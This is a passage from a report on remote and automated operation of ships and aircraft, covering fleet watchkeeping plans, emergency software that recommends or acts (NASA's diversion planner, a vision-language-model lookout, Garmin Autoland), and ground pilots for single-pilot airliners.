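A centre with several ships also needs one plan for watchkeeping and other tasks across the whole fleet (paragraph II/5.9.4). Every flag state that has issued one of the manning documents must approve it. If ten ships fly three flags, three governments have to agree that the same people can look after all of them. Getting their agreement may be slow, but without a shared plan each government could approve the staffing for its own ships without noticing that the centre had promised the same reserve operator to the others.

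Adding a ship can reopen the approval. For example, if a centre's operators are approved to control one ship and a second is added, the code states that it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions (II/6.4.2). This wording is weak, since a second ship makes simultaneous emergencies possible. Later additions also matter. Going from ten ships to eleven increases the fleet by 10% but increases the number of pairs that could have problems at the same time by 22%.

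The provision on emergency alarms may affect staffing the most. When an alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over (II/13.4.3). If those operators are also watching nine other ships, someone else must take over those nine. Two emergencies at once require two dedicated teams, which raises the question of whether one master may command several ships.

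Suppose a centre has ten ships at sea and three operators on watch. On a calm night with every ship in open water, one operator could probably watch all ten. If a fire breaks out on one ship, one operator deals with it, another watches the remaining nine, and the third is free for a second emergency. Three operators would not be enough if a sudden storm caught five ships in narrow channels. The owner could call in more staff when the forecast is bad, or schedule voyages so that ships in difficult waters never outnumber the operators on watch.

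## Software that proposes or takes emergency action

A centre with three operators on watch cannot give full attention to five ships in trouble, so owners have good reason to let software do part of the work. The software can propose a response and wait for a decision, start a response that a person may cancel, or act first and tell people afterwards. These arrangements differ mainly when no operator answers, because the first keeps waiting while the other two go ahead.

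### Proposing, acting with a veto, and acting and reporting

| Arrangement | Who can stop it | How long they have | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software recommends and a person decides | The person, by doing nothing | As long as the emergency allows | The decision comes too late, or the person approves a bad proposal without checking it |
| The software acts unless a person vetoes | Anyone with the override | A set period before it acts, and afterwards until the action is irreversible | Nobody notices an unwanted action in time, or somebody cancels a correct one |
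| The software acts and reports | Nobody, at least until the first action is over | No time | Other people have to work around an unwanted action |

The Airbus A350 has an automatic emergency descent system that its crew can veto. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the air traffic controllers' federation, reports that the system alerts the crew when the cabin loses pressure, and that the autopilot starts a rapid descent if they do not react within 15 seconds. A drone that has lost its link has to act first and report later, because nobody can reach it.

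If an operator doesn't respond, software that only recommends an action does nothing, while software that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. A designer therefore has to decide whether doing nothing or doing the wrong thing would be worse. When pilots may be losing consciousness, doing nothing is nearly always worse. But flooding a ship's engine room with carbon dioxide could kill anyone inside, so software that detects a possible fire there should wait for an operator's approval before releasing the gas.

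### Ranking diversion airports

NASA developed a tool that recommends where an aircraft in trouble should land. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, traces its development from an emergency landing planner to a ground station and then to a tablet in the cockpit. The tool collects data on weather, terrain, runways and the aircraft's condition. It scores each nearby airport on factors such as fuel, distance, medical facilities and the risk of the approach, weights the scores, and ranks the airports by their totals.

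The operator first chose one of 13 event types, which set the weights for the ranking. In a medical emergency example, the tool ranked Cheyenne above Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne had a trauma centre 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) from the airport. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could raise the weight for arrival time and run the ranking again. The operator then sent the route to the pilot, who asked air traffic control to approve it, so the operator, the pilot or the controller could stop a bad recommendation.

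*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, tested the ground station with four airline dispatchers and two pilots. In each of two 50-minute sessions, participants watched up to 30 simulated aircraft and arranged about six diversions. They had adjustable weights, a table of the underlying factors and an electronic checklist in only one of the sessions. On a nine-point scale, their confidence in their diversions averaged 7.8 with these features and 6.3 without. Confidence is weak evidence that the choices were better, and with six participants most of the other differences could be due to chance.

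Participants were lukewarm about relying on the recommendations without hesitation (5.7 out of 9 with the extra features), but gave an average of 8.0 when asked about a very hard task with little time. They would therefore rely on the software most when they had least time to check it. This may be sensible if the software chooses better than a hurried person, but it also makes uncritical approval likely. In an earlier NASA test, a participant could not tell whether the tool was putting weather, distance or time first, and relied on personal judgement instead. People can thus accept bad advice because they are short of time, or reject good advice because it is poorly explained.

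### Accepted, rejected and missing proposals

Ship operators face the same problem with proposed manoeuvres. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares reviewed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) and found that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They recommend that displays show how close another ship will come, how soon, and which collision-avoidance rule the software is applying.

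Suppose software proposes a turn to starboard to avoid a fishing boat. Before accepting, the operator needs to know what the proposal is based on, and above all whether the software has detected the boat's nets. An operator who rejects the turn, perhaps because the skipper has just called on the radio, needs to know the next-best option and how much time is left to choose it. An empty panel could mean that the software has found no danger, found no safe manoeuvre, or stopped working, so the display should show which.

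A full explanation takes time to read. Zhang and colleagues propose a system that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. This could prevent overload, but a wrong estimate might hide a detail the operator needed. A safer design would always show the proposal, the main reason for it and the time remaining, and let the operator open the rest of the explanation.

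### A vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre

A blue and white flag on a buoy can mean divers are below. A sailor knows this, but ordinary collision-avoidance software may treat the buoy as a small obstacle and pass close to it. Christensen and colleagues built Semantic Lookout to handle such cases after an alert and before the operator takes over. It uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text.

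When a simpler, faster program detects an unusual scene and raises the alert, Semantic Lookout takes one image from the forward camera and identifies the water in it. It generates short, straight paths ahead of the boat, discards any that pass within 40 pixels of anything but water, and numbers up to 15 of the rest on the image. Option 0 is to hold position. The model picks a number and describes the hazard, its implications and the action, each in at most 15 words. The boat follows the path at 1 knot until it reaches the end, the operator takes over or the alert clears.

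The model can choose only from manoeuvres that other software has already checked. If it takes too long or gives an invalid answer, or if there is no safe path, the boat holds position and notifies the centre. Christensen and colleagues designed the manoeuvre to leave the voyage plan unchanged so that it would not need the master's approval under the draft MASS Code.

The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. The boat combines the two commands as follows:

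thrust = (1 − α) × software command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick command

The value of α rises from 0 to 1 as control passes to the operator. At first the joystick command has half weight and the software's command has full weight. If the two commands are equal and opposite, the boat initially follows the software at half thrust, and the commands cancel out only when α reaches one third. This matters little at 1 knot, when the software commands only gentle thrust and a firm push on the joystick outweighs it. A faster ship would need a quicker transition to meet IMO's call for immediate control.

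### How well the model chose

The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some with several settings for how long they reason. The 40 harbour scenes showed diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs, with ten scenes of each. The diver flags and people were real, but the researchers used AI to add the fires and signs to photographs taken from the boat.

The first test measured whether a model understood the scene. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a description written by a person. The best score was 0.87, from GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, which took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 did nearly as well, scoring 0.83 in under 6 seconds. The models did poorly on small, unfamiliar objects such as diver flags, which they often mistook for ordinary buoys. About 64% of the answers on diver flags fell in the bottom quarter of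 all scores, compared with 1% of those on fires.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the options for each image, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them approved it. The researchers ran each model three times per scene and used the majority choice. They compared the models with simple rules that ignore what the objects mean.

| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the raters' best choices | Response time |
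|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | Almost none |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | Almost none |

The best model made an acceptable choice in 27 of the 40 scenes, compared with 20 for the better of these two rules. With so few scenes, the margins of error overlap. The researchers also used the same scenes to pick the best of many model settings, which probably inflated its score. An operator who approved every choice the model made would have approved 13 unacceptable ones.

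The researchers simulated the boat's path in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the model's choices had taken it an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course took it 4.3 metres closer. The model's results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away, so a few good choices account for much of the average.

Finally, they ran the system five times on a real boat in a harbour, with a diver flag on a buoy and operators ashore. Someone triggered the alert by hand. In the run the paper describes in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path down the middle of the channel, well clear of the buoy. The operator then took control and brought the boat to the dock. The model took about 30 seconds to answer, during which a ship at 12 knots would travel 185 metres. The operators wanted a constant, obvious sign of who had control, and preferred markings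 on the camera image to long text or a separate map.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably choose better and faster. But a better model would still have only one forward camera, straight paths to choose from and a single decision that it could not revise. It would also depend on the faster program's alert, so if that program failed to detect the flag, the model would not examine it.

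### How Garmin Autoland takes over

Emergency software with far more authority is already in wide use on small aircraft. Garmin's Autoland can take over an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated, choose an airport and land there. Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now have it.

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the controls, if the aircraft has needed automatic levelling for some time, or after an emergency descent. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), when the cabin loses pressure, a separate function normally begins the emergency descent, turning the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and taking it down to 15,000 feet (4,600 metres). If nobody has switched that function off by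 then, Autoland activates. People on board have two minutes to cancel an automatic activation before Autoland takes control, but at most ten seconds if someone pressed the button. After that, the pilot can still cancel by disconnecting the autopilot.

Autoland searches for an airport within 200 nautical miles (370 km), or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is shorter. It takes into account the weather, wind and runway length, and gives preference to airports with a control tower. The runway must have a published satellite-navigation approach. Autoland is unlikely to choose government airfields or airports with more than 15 million passengers a year. Newer versions can rule out airports with announced closures, but not every aircraft has the update, and some versions may still select a closed runway.

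The aircraft sets its transponder to the emergency code 7700 and broadcasts a Mayday call. It then normally flies straight for 25 seconds, which the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes as a pause for controllers to move other traffic. Its next message gives the aircraft's registration, the words "pilot incapacitation", its position, the chosen airport and runway, and the time to landing. The aircraft sends further messages on the emergency frequency, and on the airport's own frequency during the last 12 nautical miles (22 km).

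Autoland does not follow instructions from controllers or look out for other aircraft, and it cannot abandon the landing if something is blocking the runway. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. GPS jamming could therefore prevent it from landing even on a clear day.

### A landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. The aircraft was a twin-engine King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. Garmin had not designed Autoland for these circumstances.

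The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current, an aviation news site, covered the case, so the closest thing to a first-hand account comes from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The company said the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet (7,000 metres). The emergency descent and then Autoland engaged automatically. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland on while they monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

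In a statement quoted by AIN (2025), the company's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the decision was made because the aircraft was in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on it, and the pilots did not know why the pressure had failed. He also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing) function of the Garmin emergency systems". The pilots could cancel the automatic landing, but they could not keep it and choose their own radio frequency. When one of them said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, another voice replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it.

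Autoland also broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority advises controllers and airports to assume a medical emergency when they hear this message, but that assumption would have been wrong in this case. A third message, such as "crew conscious and monitoring", would be easy to add and would help controllers decide whether to expect a reply.

The pilots' decision is harder to judge than the outcome suggests. Regulators let Garmin meet lower reliability standards than those for automatic landing systems on airliners because, without Autoland, an aircraft with no working pilot would probably crash. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashes once in 100 landings. A passenger who would otherwise crash nine times out of ten would be much safer using it. But if two healthy pilots would crash once in 1,000 landings in the same weather, using Autoland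 would make a crash ten times as likely. However, lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without people noticing, so pilots who have just lost cabin pressure have some reason to distrust their own confidence.

Garmin declined to tell The Air Current which standards regulators had relaxed, so outsiders cannot replace the invented figure with a real one. One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of landing safely too. That landing was still the only recorded real-world activation in October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). The count evidently leaves out brief activations. In September 2024, an object hit a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas, and preliminary data show that Autoland came on twice, for 10 seconds each time. The pilot landed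 the jet safely.

### What controllers and other pilots have to do

Controllers and other pilots cannot overrule Autoland while it is flying an aircraft. At 250 knots, the aircraft covers 3.2 km during the 25-second pause, then turns towards an airport that Autoland has selected, and controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way. IFATCA supports these systems because they are likely to save lives, but warns that controllers know too little about them and that ICAO has not set standards for how they should behave.

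Manufacturers program automatic emergency descents differently. After a loss of cabin pressure, some Dassault jets turn 90 degrees to the left before levelling off at 15,000 feet. An A350 may move about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) to the right of its route and fly parallel to it while descending. The rules for pilots also vary by region. In Europe, a pilot should turn away from the route before an emergency descent, whereas over the North Atlantic the pilot should descend midway between two of the parallel tracks that airliners follow. A controller who doesn't know which system is flying the aircraft cannot predict its path.

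Published descriptions of Autoland conflict on whether it responds to the onboard collision-warning system, TCAS. IFATCA, citing a magazine article, writes that Autoland can follow TCAS instructions. The British regulator says that it does not respond to them, and the FAA says that the two systems are not linked. Other pilots should assume that the regulators are right, because they could collide with the aircraft if they wrongly expect it to climb or descend.

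The European research project SOLO has been testing what controllers should do if an airliner loses its only pilot. In its simulations, the aircraft stays on an agreed stretch of route for seven minutes if it is cruising, or three if it is already near its destination. This gives controllers much more warning than Autoland's 25 seconds, but it also delays the landing, and controllers' representatives said a faster landing is better. The German air traffic service DFS tried closing the runway to other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles (46 km) away, while the Spanish research centre CRIDA suggested 50. At an average speed of 150 knots, the runway would be closed for 10 minutes under the DFS approach and 20 under CRIDA's.

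The project has not settled who is responsible for keeping aircraft apart during such a landing. IFATCA believes the emergency aircraft is responsible for its own path, while controllers keep others away from it and do not expect it to follow instructions. This is practical, but it works only if controllers hear the aircraft's messages. In many places they do not have to monitor the emergency frequency, and some cannot. SOLO's managers had not considered letting a controller ask the aircraft to repeat a message, although they expect the regular broadcasts to make up for this.

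### Towards the centre or away from it

Better AI could move emergency decisions to the centre. An operator who receives two or three clear options, with the reasons for each, can handle cases that would otherwise need a specialist or a crew on board. Results from the NASA ground station give this some support. Participants handled about six diversions in 50 minutes, and Battiste and colleagues report that their workload was lower with the features that explained the recommendations.

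Better AI could also make the centre less necessary, because the craft could recognise a danger and act before anyone at the centre understood it. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant, told The Air Current that automating a whole task is generally safer because it reduces errors in how people and machines work together. Software that makes choices clearer could also reduce the need for the centre if the crew can use it on board. When NASA put its planner on a cockpit tablet, the 12 airline pilots who tried it said its airport information resembled what they would get from dispatchers on the ground.

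Each prediction fits certain kinds of emergency. The time available matters most, followed by who has the information needed for a good decision. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Emergency | Time for a useful response | Information that matters | Where better AI is likely to move the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another craft suddenly turns into the way | Seconds on an aircraft, up to a few minutes on a ship | Position and speed of both craft | To the craft |
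| The data link fails | From seconds to minutes | Whatever the craft can sense | To the craft, since the centre cannot reach it |
| A diver flag appears ahead | Under a minute to slow down, longer to find a way round | The meaning of the flag and where the divers are | To the craft for slowing down, and to the centre for the new route |
| A passenger falls ill | Tens of minutes | Hospitals, weather and open runways | To the centre, if it knows more than the crew |
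| A fire breaks out in a ship's cargo | Minutes to contain it, hours to choose a port | The cargo, the available tugs and which ports will accept the ship | To the craft for closing vents, and to the centre for the port |

In the last three cases, a decision may depend on a phone call. A harbour master can refuse entry to a burning ship even if the ship's software has ranked the ports perfectly by distance and depth, and an operator may be able to negotiate. AI at the centre could help the operator compare the options and track the replies, but better AI on the ship would make little difference to that negotiation.

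The time limits will shift as models get faster. A model that needs 30 seconds to recognise a diver flag is too slow for a ship that must turn within 20. If it needed one second, it could handle a judgement that now requires a person. But the models that Christensen and colleagues tested ran on the AI companies' servers, and the boat had to reach them over the internet. If the boat lost its link, it would lose access to both the model and the operator. The researchers suggest trying smaller models that could run on board, which would solve this problem if those models are good enough at recognising rare hazards.

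None of these studies tested the same emergency with both a craft that acted immediately and an operator who chose from the software's proposals. A simulator study could compare the two in quick and slow emergencies, and should include some in which the software is wrong. The best design will often have the craft slow down, descend or hold position straight away, and then let an operator decide where it should go. Autoland makes both decisions because Garmin assumed that nobody on board could fly. An uncrewed aircraft with a working link has a pilot on the ground, who should be able to change the airport without cancelling the landing system.

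## Ground pilots for airliners with one pilot and for passenger aircraft with none

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Some manufacturers would like to reduce that to one, at first only during the cruise. In most research concepts, a pilot on the ground would do part of the second pilot's work, and would land the aircraft if the pilot on board collapsed. A few small aircraft already carry passengers with no pilot on board, so any pilot who intervenes must do so from the ground.

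### What the second pilot does

At any moment, one of an airliner's two pilots flies and the other monitors. According to the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union, the monitoring pilot watches the instruments and the other pilot, manages the checklists and talks to air traffic control.

The second pilot also catches mistakes. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a simulator experiment in which a pilot alone in the cockpit during a medical emergency made an error in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned from resting.

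Finally, the second pilot can land the aircraft if the first cannot. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The comparison is not quite fair, because accident records tend to leave out cases in which a lone pilot recovered in time, and none of the charter aircraft had an automatic emergency landing system.

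### Which tasks could move to the ground

In *The Ground Station Operator in Single Pilot Operations*, Martins, Lieb and Friedrich (2022) examined who could do each of the second pilot's tasks during departure and arrival. They compared a passive ground pilot, who mostly monitors, with an active one, who works more like a co-pilot.

| Who would do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Software | Changing radio frequencies, warning of missed checklist items, calling out speeds and heights, comparing the flight with its clearance, setting flaps and landing gear |
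| The pilot on board | Setting the autopilot, watching for hazards outside, dealing with the cabin crew |
| The ground pilot, active or passive | Talking to the airline, following the weather, monitoring engines and systems, watching the pilot's mental state |
| The ground pilot, only if active | Talking to air traffic control, recording what controllers say, programming route changes |

The two roles differ in the last row. An active ground pilot would relieve the pilot on board at the busiest times, but would have to confirm every clearance with that pilot remotely, whereas two pilots in a cockpit today can do this with a nod. The pilot on board would still have to handle a late runway change alone, because there would be no time to discuss it.

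Martins and colleagues prefer a passive role for the ground pilot. They doubt that an active ground pilot would take over any faster if the pilot on board collapsed, and think an active ground pilot might cause the pilot on board to lose track of the flight. They analysed the tasks involved but did not run an experiment. The passive role also leaves the ground pilot monitoring a system that almost never needs intervention, which people do badly.

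### From a collapse in cruise to a landing

*Toward single pilot operations* (Martins, Lieb and colleagues) sets out a full procedure for large airliners, developed by the European research project SAFELAND. The project began with three versions. If the pilot collapsed, the main responsibility would fall to the software, to a ground pilot, or to a ground pilot supported by air traffic controllers. Outside experts liked the version with controllers least, partly because they doubted that controllers could take on extra duties. The final concept combines the other two.

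SAFELAND calls its ground pilots "ground station operators". A departure operator supports one aircraft from the gate to about 10,000 feet (3,000 metres). A cruise operator then supports several aircraft at once. An arrival operator takes one aircraft from the start of its descent to the gate, and a stand-by operator waits for emergencies during cruise. Every normal flight therefore includes at least two handovers on the ground, and the Nogales crash showed that a difference between two consoles can be dangerous.

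If the pilot collapses in cruise, the concept has eight steps.

| Step | In the aircraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | A health monitor detects the collapse, and software disables the cockpit controls so that the pilot cannot move them by accident | Nobody has acted yet |
| 2. Alert | The autopilot follows the last clearance | The cruise operator can change the heading, altitude or speed, and calls the pilot to rule out a false alarm |
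| 3. Declaration | The transponder sends the emergency code | The cruise operator declares the incapacitation, takes control, and tells controllers and the airline |
| 4. Handover | The autopilot keeps flying | The stand-by operator studies the flight, then accepts control |
| 5. Options | Software lists suitable airports | The stand-by operator compares them |
| 6. Choice | The autopilot keeps flying | The stand-by operator picks one, with help from controllers and the airline |
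| 7. Route | Software rejects any order beyond the aircraft's performance limits | The stand-by operator obtains clearances and sends the route |
| 8. Landing | The aircraft lands itself | The stand-by operator monitors |

There is no handover during departure or arrival, because the operator on duty is already watching only that aircraft. No one on the ground flies with a stick and throttle in any phase of flight.

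The savings depend heavily on the length of the flight. Suppose that departure takes 20 minutes of an operator's time and arrival 40, and that a cruise operator divides attention equally among five aircraft. A 90-minute flight has 30 minutes of cruise, which costs 6 minutes of that operator's time, so the ground work comes to 66 minutes and saves little compared with a second pilot. A six-hour flight needs two hours of ground work in place of six hours in the cockpit. (Neither figure includes the stand-by operator, who must be on duty whether or not anyone collapses.)

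SAFELAND also assumed that the data link never drops out and that a monitor recognises the pilot's incapacitation. It covered only total incapacitation. Martins and colleagues did not expect anyone to use the concept before 2035.

### Ten people try the procedure

Martins, Lieb and colleagues, in *Evaluation of operating procedures for single pilot incapacitation*, tested the concept with five pilots from the airline SWISS and five Swedish air traffic controllers. Each day, one pilot and one controller took part in two runs. In the first, the pilot acted as arrival operator for a flight descending towards Düsseldorf. In the second, the pilot acted as stand-by operator for a flight from Zurich to Kyiv whose own pilot collapsed over Hungary. A member of the project team played the cruise operator, who was also supporting four other aircraft.

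The controllers were satisfied, and one said the work differed very little from an ordinary day. All five pilots rated communication with the controllers as good. But four felt they were not fully in control without a way to fly manually, and three wanted a second person on the ground to share the decisions. Every emergency would then require two people on the ground, as in a two-pilot cockpit. The pilots also wanted more information, such as a camera view of the cockpit and a way to talk to the cabin crew.

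This is useful evidence about who should talk to whom, but weak evidence about safety, because the researchers relied mainly on questionnaires, interviews and observation. The weather was good, the link worked, no other system on the aircraft failed, and every alarm was genuine. The pilots had only a short training session on an unfamiliar console, which explains some of their complaints.

### When the pilot is not incapacitated

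The health monitor's false alarms could easily outnumber its real ones. An Australian study cited by Martins and colleagues found 29 incapacitations per million departures, each affecting one pilot. With one pilot on board instead of two, there might be about 15. If the monitor raised a false alarm on one flight in 10,000 (an invented figure), a million flights would produce 100 false alarms, and about 87% of all alarms would be false.

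The cruise operator's voice call should resolve these cases, but the operator could not tell by voice alone whether a silent pilot had a broken headset or had collapsed. Martins and colleagues write that a pilot can take back control after a false alarm, but do not say how. They are also inconsistent about who is in command in the meantime. In one passage the ground operator becomes pilot in command once able to send orders, and in another only after confirming that the pilot is incapacitated.

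In *Single-pilot operations*, Berendsen, who flies Boeing 747s for Lufthansa, imagines a business jet pilot who wakes from a permitted rest to find the aircraft descending. The pilot asks for control back, but the system keeps control because it has detected incapacitation, and the aircraft lands in Libya instead of Qatar. Berendsen writes that planners of reduced-crew flights want an irreversible takeover because they also have to prepare for a pilot who means harm. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft.

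SAFELAND's reversible takeover would not reliably stop a pilot who intended to crash the aircraft, because that pilot could pass any test of alertness. An irreversible takeover would leave a healthy pilot unable to regain control after a false alarm. Berendsen counts six cases of murder-suicide by airline pilots since 1970, so false alarms would be far more common, but most would lead only to a diversion. A stronger reason to let the pilot regain control is that the data link could fail. If that happened after a false alarm had disabled the cockpit controls, nobody on board or on the ground could steer the aircraft. The pilot therefore needs a way to regain control that works without the data link or the ground pilot's consent.

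The pilot could regain the controls by operating a guarded switch and correctly answering a simple question on the screen, such as the aircraft's present altitude. If the pilot's speech still sounded slurred, the ground pilot could ask a cabin crew member to check on them. This would not catch every impaired pilot, since one short of oxygen might read out the altitude correctly and still make a bad decision a minute later.

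### The European agency's study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) funded research on two ideas. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole flight alone. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots are on board, but one rests during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. Rutten, Zon and Roelen's final report covers the second, which is the smaller change from two-pilot flying.

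The researchers listed situations that airline crews already handle, such as a fuel leak, a fire or an unruly passenger, and worked out what would change with only one pilot in the cockpit. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In the experiments, one pilot flew alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time for the resting pilot to wake up and return.

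They found several problems:

- **Waking up.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the simulator found it unrealistic to stay out of an emergency for a fixed recovery time, especially if the resting pilot was the captain.
- **Fatigue.** In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Detecting incapacitation.** In an older simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind.
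- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet (10,700 metres), a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.
- **Toilet breaks.** The pilot flying cannot leave the seat, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average.

More encouragingly, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test the worst case.

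The survey also shows a gap in the SAFELAND concept. Pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or on about one in 250 two-hour flights. That is far more often than the total collapse SAFELAND planned for. The survey did not define "subtle", and the figure probably includes ordinary tiredness, but tiredness is also a risk when a pilot flies alone.

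The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew flights are as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. They did not prove that such flights must be less safe. Manufacturers had shared few details of the systems they plan to install, so nobody could test whether those systems would make the flights as safe.

In the separate report on single-pilot flights, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reason that the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land itself if its pilot collapsed. The pilot of such an aircraft would mainly contribute by making decisions in unforeseen situations. They see two problems with using a ground pilot as a backup. The link has to be secure and reliable, and nobody understands well enough how boredom followed by a sudden emergency affects the person at the console. They also reject giving each aircraft its own ground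 pilot for the whole flight, because this would complicate communication without any clear benefit over two pilots on board.

After the study, EASA turned its rulemaking towards better cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. It left open the option of smaller crews in the longer term, if a "Smart Cockpit" that can monitor the crew and reduce their workload first proves its benefit in two-pilot flights. Starting with two pilots makes sense, because if the system fails to detect that a pilot has collapsed, this does much less harm when another pilot is in the cockpit.

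### Manufacturers and unions

Harris writes in *Single-pilot airline operations* (2022) that many manufacturers are working on single-pilot airliners for financial and operational reasons, and that cargo flights might start in the early 2030s, with passenger flights later in the decade. That forecast predates EASA's decision to halt its single-pilot certification efforts. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said its aims for extended minimum-crew flights included detecting drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit, giving more help with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. The trade publication AFM, in *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), expected Airbus to continue its research after EASA's decision.

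Rutten, Zon and Roelen expect no savings from extended minimum-crew flights unless regulators also let crews work longer hours. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) believes that longer hours are the purpose of these flights, and that airlines would then remove the second pilot altogether. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, writes that a pilot in a remote location lacks the perspective the job requires. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots' representatives said EASA's study vindicated them but acknowledged that it was "not a final verdict".

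Pilots have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so their predictions deserve caution. But the unions make a strong technical point. Berendsen argues that two pilots in a cockpit can replace each other completely, because both can see the same things and reach the same controls. A ground pilot can replace the pilot on board only while the link works.

### Does a ground pilot need to share the danger?

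Pilots on board share the passengers' danger, so they have a personal reason to get the aircraft down safely. Joslin argues in *Remote pilots and ‘shared fates’* that ground pilots lack this "shared fate" and may therefore take risks that a pilot on board would refuse.

Joslin first cites transcripts from crashes of US military drones, in which the crews sound detached. One person says, "Okay, I think it just fell out of the sky." But these aircraft had nobody on board, and the crews might have sounded very different with 200 passengers on board. A casual tone also does not show that they took more risks.

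The second piece of evidence is better. Joslin cites studies in which remote pilots manoeuvred less aggressively when their control station moved with the aircraft, which he attributes to a feeling of shared fate. But pilots can also feel from the movement how hard the aircraft is turning, so they may have been better informed. Joslin's proposed remedies, including vibration, engine noise and the smell of smoke, would be worth trying whichever explanation is right.

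Working from the ground also has advantages. A pilot dealing with smoke in the cockpit may have to wear a mask and goggles while looking for the fire, which Rutten and colleagues call one of the most stressful situations a pilot can face. A ground pilot can look for the same fault in clean air, cannot pass out if the cabin loses pressure, and can finish a shift while the flight continues.

Pilots on the ground do not always stay calm, however. The Watchkeeper crew were in no danger when they cut the engine of a climbing aircraft. A ground pilot can also be bored or fixated on one display, and DroneLife (2026), a trade publication, suggests that not sharing the fate of those on board makes such fixation worse. But the Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his aircraft even though he shared his passengers' fate.

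Neither Joslin's evidence nor EASA's study compares how pilots make the same decision on board and on the ground. Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving two groups of pilots identical information and movement and telling only one group that they are flying remotely, although a simulator can't reproduce the fear of dying. If the remote group accepted more risk, Joslin's case would be much stronger. Even then, other incentives might make up for some of the difference, since air traffic controllers take great care even though they don't share the passengers' fate either.

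### Passenger aircraft with no pilot on board

The Chinese manufacturer EHang has the most advanced approvals described here. Its EH216-S has two seats, 16 rotors, a range of about 30 km and a maximum flight time of about 25 minutes, according to Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội*. China's aviation authority has approved the design, its production and its airworthiness, and has certified companies to operate it.

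EHang's *EH216-S Completes Central Asia's First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026) describes the aircraft as already in commercial operation, but passengers in Hefei could not yet buy tickets in August. The delay followed a serious accident in June involving a piloted light aircraft, after which regulators became more cautious, according to 吴 (2026) in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, published in China's National Business Daily. Trial flights in Hefei mainly carried invited guests. Regular paid service in China was still behind schedule in late November, according to the investor article *EHang Aktie*.

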